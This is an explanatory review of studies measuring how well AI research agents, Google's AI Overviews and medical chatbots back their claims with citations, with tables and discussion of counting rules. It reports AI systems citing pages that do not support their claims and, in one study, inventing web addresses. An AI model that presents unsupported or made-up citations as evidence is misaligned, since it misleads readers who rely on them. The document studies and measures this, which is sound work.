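Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web many times and write a report with citations. Software split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations, and put every pair through three yes/no checks: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether the page supports the specific facts. An LLM judge did the last two checks, and the researchers calibrated its fact checks by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand. A sentence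 fails the fact check if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention the facts, or leaves the judge uncertain.

The table shows seven of the models. The first column of figures is the share of queries for which the model produced valid citations.

| Model | Queries with citations | Link opens | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
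| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links opened. All 11 proprietary models scored above 80% on relevance, but their support scores ranged from 39% to 77%.

Suppose a report says that the repairs to Harrow Bridge cost 15 million dollars and links to a source. The link works and the page is about the repairs, but it gives the cost as 12 million. A reader who skims the page may not notice the error. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. According to the article, citations as usually displayed often show only that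 the source exists.

Some of the failures may come from the evaluation method. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software also attaches it to all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may have cited it only for the last one. The software scores each citation separately, so two pages that support a sentence only when read together could both fail. Both would count under Liu and colleagues' 2023 rules.

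Pixtral Large scores higher than GPT-5.4 on support only because the score leaves out the 83% of queries for which Pixtral produced no valid citations. The main results also probably come from 30 queries per model, although the paper describes 130. All the published success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, and several would be impossible with 130 queries.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop in support to information overload, since a model with more sources has more chances to credit a fact to the wrong one.

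That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The starting scores, at two calls, are also uncertain because they could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6.

### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (November 2026) reported that one in nine claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results, lacks support in the cited sources. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, for which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used an LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into single claims and compare 98,020 of them with the text of the pages that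 the same overview cited.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page supports the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11% of unsupported claims. The "vague" label is lenient. It was applied to a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., although the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with a typical length for the show. If vague claims counted as unsupported, the rate would be 15%.

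Although 11% of claims were unsupported, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. If each of the roughly 13 claims in an average overview had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews of that length would have support for every claim (0.89¹³). The actual share is higher because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews.

The 11% rate may be too high, because the researchers did not read social media pages, including YouTube videos. If those pages supported every failed claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote an overview and when the software saved the cited page.

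On the other hand, the grader may have passed too many claims. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with two, both of which were too generous. One of those two verdicts was "clear". That label covers 85% of the data, but because only 20 of its verdicts were checked, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1% to 24%. Some of those errors would be minor, such as labeling a claim "clear" when it should have been "vague".

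### A much lower figure for health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected AI Overviews in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. They compared each statement only with the pages cited for it. Those pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that could be scored. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, the overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages advised this.

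The grader was HallOumi, a small model trained to check claims against documents. On a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi marked 54 as supported, while human coders marked 67. Correcting for HallOumi's stricter grading raises the estimated share of supported statements, among all those scored, to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%.

That is still far below the 89% in the other study, which found support for 95% of claims in its health category. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. But HallOumi found support for only 52% of statements even on the questions they classed as least complex, so complexity within their sample explains little of the gap. The other study's health category contained only 74 overviews, all from trending searches, so neither figure describes health searches in general.

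The rule for matching claims to pages probably affects the results too. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery count a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if Google attached that page to a different sentence. Their result is therefore closer to measuring whether the sources support the overview as a whole than whether each citation is in the right place.

### Statements or whole answers?

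*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated test called SourceCheckup to evaluate seven models on 800 medical questions. The test splits each answer into statements and checks each one against the sources the model provides, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Across the models, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers had at least one unsupported statement.

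In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, GPT-4, used as the grader, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, four of the five models tested in that version invented a significant share of their web addresses, while the one that searched the web first did not. The models are now old, so the study's results are a baseline for 2024 and early 2025, not an estimate for current models.

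The 50–90% range is easy to misquote. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery appear to report it as a share of statements, which makes the models look much worse than they were.

A similar mistake occurred with another study of AI Overviews. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes tests by Oumi, which developed HallOumi, using factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. Across 1,609 overviews, 67% of claims had support, but only 39% of the overviews gave the correct answer and had support for every claim. The grader, a newer version of HallOumi, received only the excerpts that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page would not count.

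Oumi also compared the Gemini 2 version of the overviews with the later Gemini 3 version on the same 158 questions. The share of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. These are shares of all 158 answers, although The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the rates would be about 42% and 60%.

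### Correct answers with the wrong evidence

In CiteVQA, a model has to answer a question about one or more PDFs and draw a box around each piece of evidence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested 20 models on 1,897 questions. An LLM judge rated the answer and the relevance of the evidence from 0 to 5, and software calculated recall for the crucial evidence. A response counts as a success if

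answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

The relevance option lets a model earn credit for valid evidence outside the reference boxes, such as a second copy of the same figure.

| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Correct answer with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
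| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest answer score of all 20 models but came third on the combined measure. The answer score is an average grade, not a share of correct answers, so the 28-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores doesn't mean that it gave 28% of its correct answers with bad evidence. Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Depending on the model, wrong pages or wrong parts of a page accounted for 35% to 52% of failures, slightly misplaced boxes for 1% to 5%, and wrong answers for the rest.

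The researchers conclude that models cite the wrong evidence, and that the errors are not just badly drawn boxes. For some models, it is harder to tell these two problems apart. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but its boxes contained blank space or cut-off text. It may have found the right passage but given the wrong coordinates.

The quality of a system's citations can also be a poor guide to the quality of its answers. Agnoli and colleagues scored the AI Overviews against criteria written by doctors and found almost no correlation (0.01) between those scores and the share of supported statements.

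*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared models' citations with human judgments of relevance, using a benchmark of 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 human-annotated passages. The best model's citations had an F1 of 58.9% against the relevant passages. When no retrieved passage could answer the question, models declined to answer at most 31% of the time.

An answer can be fully supported by its citations and still have an F1 below 100%, so an F1 of 58.9% doesn't mean that 41% of claims lacked support. Suppose annotators mark sentences 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9 of the bridge source as relevant, and a system cites only 3, 4 and 7, which fully support its answer. Recall is 3/5 and F1 is 75%. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

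### How one answer can score 0% or 100%

The following answer about the bridge makes four claims, and two of them cite a page with the full source text:

1. Harrow Bridge reopened in May 2019 (cites the page).
2. The repairs cost 12 million dollars (no citation).
3. A grant covered half of the cost (cites the page).
4. The council plans a second bridge (cites a page that won't load).

| Counting rule | Score |
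|---|---|
| Count only claims whose cited pages load | 2/2 (100%) |
| Check every claim against all the cited pages that load | 3/4 (75%) |
| Count uncited claims and unreadable pages as failures | 2/4 (50%) |
| Count whole answers with full support | 0/1 (0%) |

None of these scores involves a disagreement about what the page says. The four studies of web citations apply different rules to the same problems:

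| Study | What the grader compares | Claims without a citation | Unreadable pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | A sentence with one cited page | Attached to the next citation | Counted as failed links |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | A claim with all pages the overview cites | Checked like any other claim | Left out, but the claim still counts |
| Webb | A claim with the excerpts the overview cites | Checked like any other claim | Whole overview excluded |
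| Agnoli and colleagues | A statement with its own cited pages | Reported separately | Statement set aside unless another page supports it |

The counts published by Agnoli and colleagues show how much such rules can change a real result. They set aside 2,618 statements because the readable pages didn't support them and at least one other page was unavailable. They also found 4,996 factual statements without a citation. Using HallOumi's uncorrected verdicts, the possible rates are:

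| Statements included | Supported |
|---|---|
| Only those the researchers could score | 5,735/12,175 (47%) |
| Also those set aside, if all had support | 8,353/14,793 (56%) |
| Also those set aside, if none had support | 5,735/14,793 (39%) |
| Scored statements plus uncited ones, counted as failures | 5,735/17,171 (33%) |

The rate for cited statements is the one to use when deciding whether to trust a citation, but uncited statements should also count when judging whether the citations are enough to check an entire answer. In this study, 9% of overviews cited nothing, rising to 18% for questions the researchers classed as high risk.

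### Do newer models cite better?

Comparing models within one study avoids most of these problems because the questions, counting rules and grader stay the same. Each row below gives percentages on one study's own measure.

| Older and newer model | What the study measured | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Supported facts in web research reports | 59 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Supported facts in web research reports | 77 | 54 |
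| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Supported facts in web research reports | 52 | 59 |
| Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 in AI Overviews | Correct answers with full support | 52 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Correct answers with good evidence in PDFs | 34 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Correct answers with good evidence in PDFs | 47 | 76 |

GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 when it had to point to evidence in PDFs, but worse when it had to find its own sources on the web. Part of the gain on PDFs came from better answers, since the average answer score rose from 71.5 to 87.1. The web results may partly reflect how much each model searched and wrote. Newer models have been released since these tests, and the mixed results give little basis for guessing whether their citations are better.
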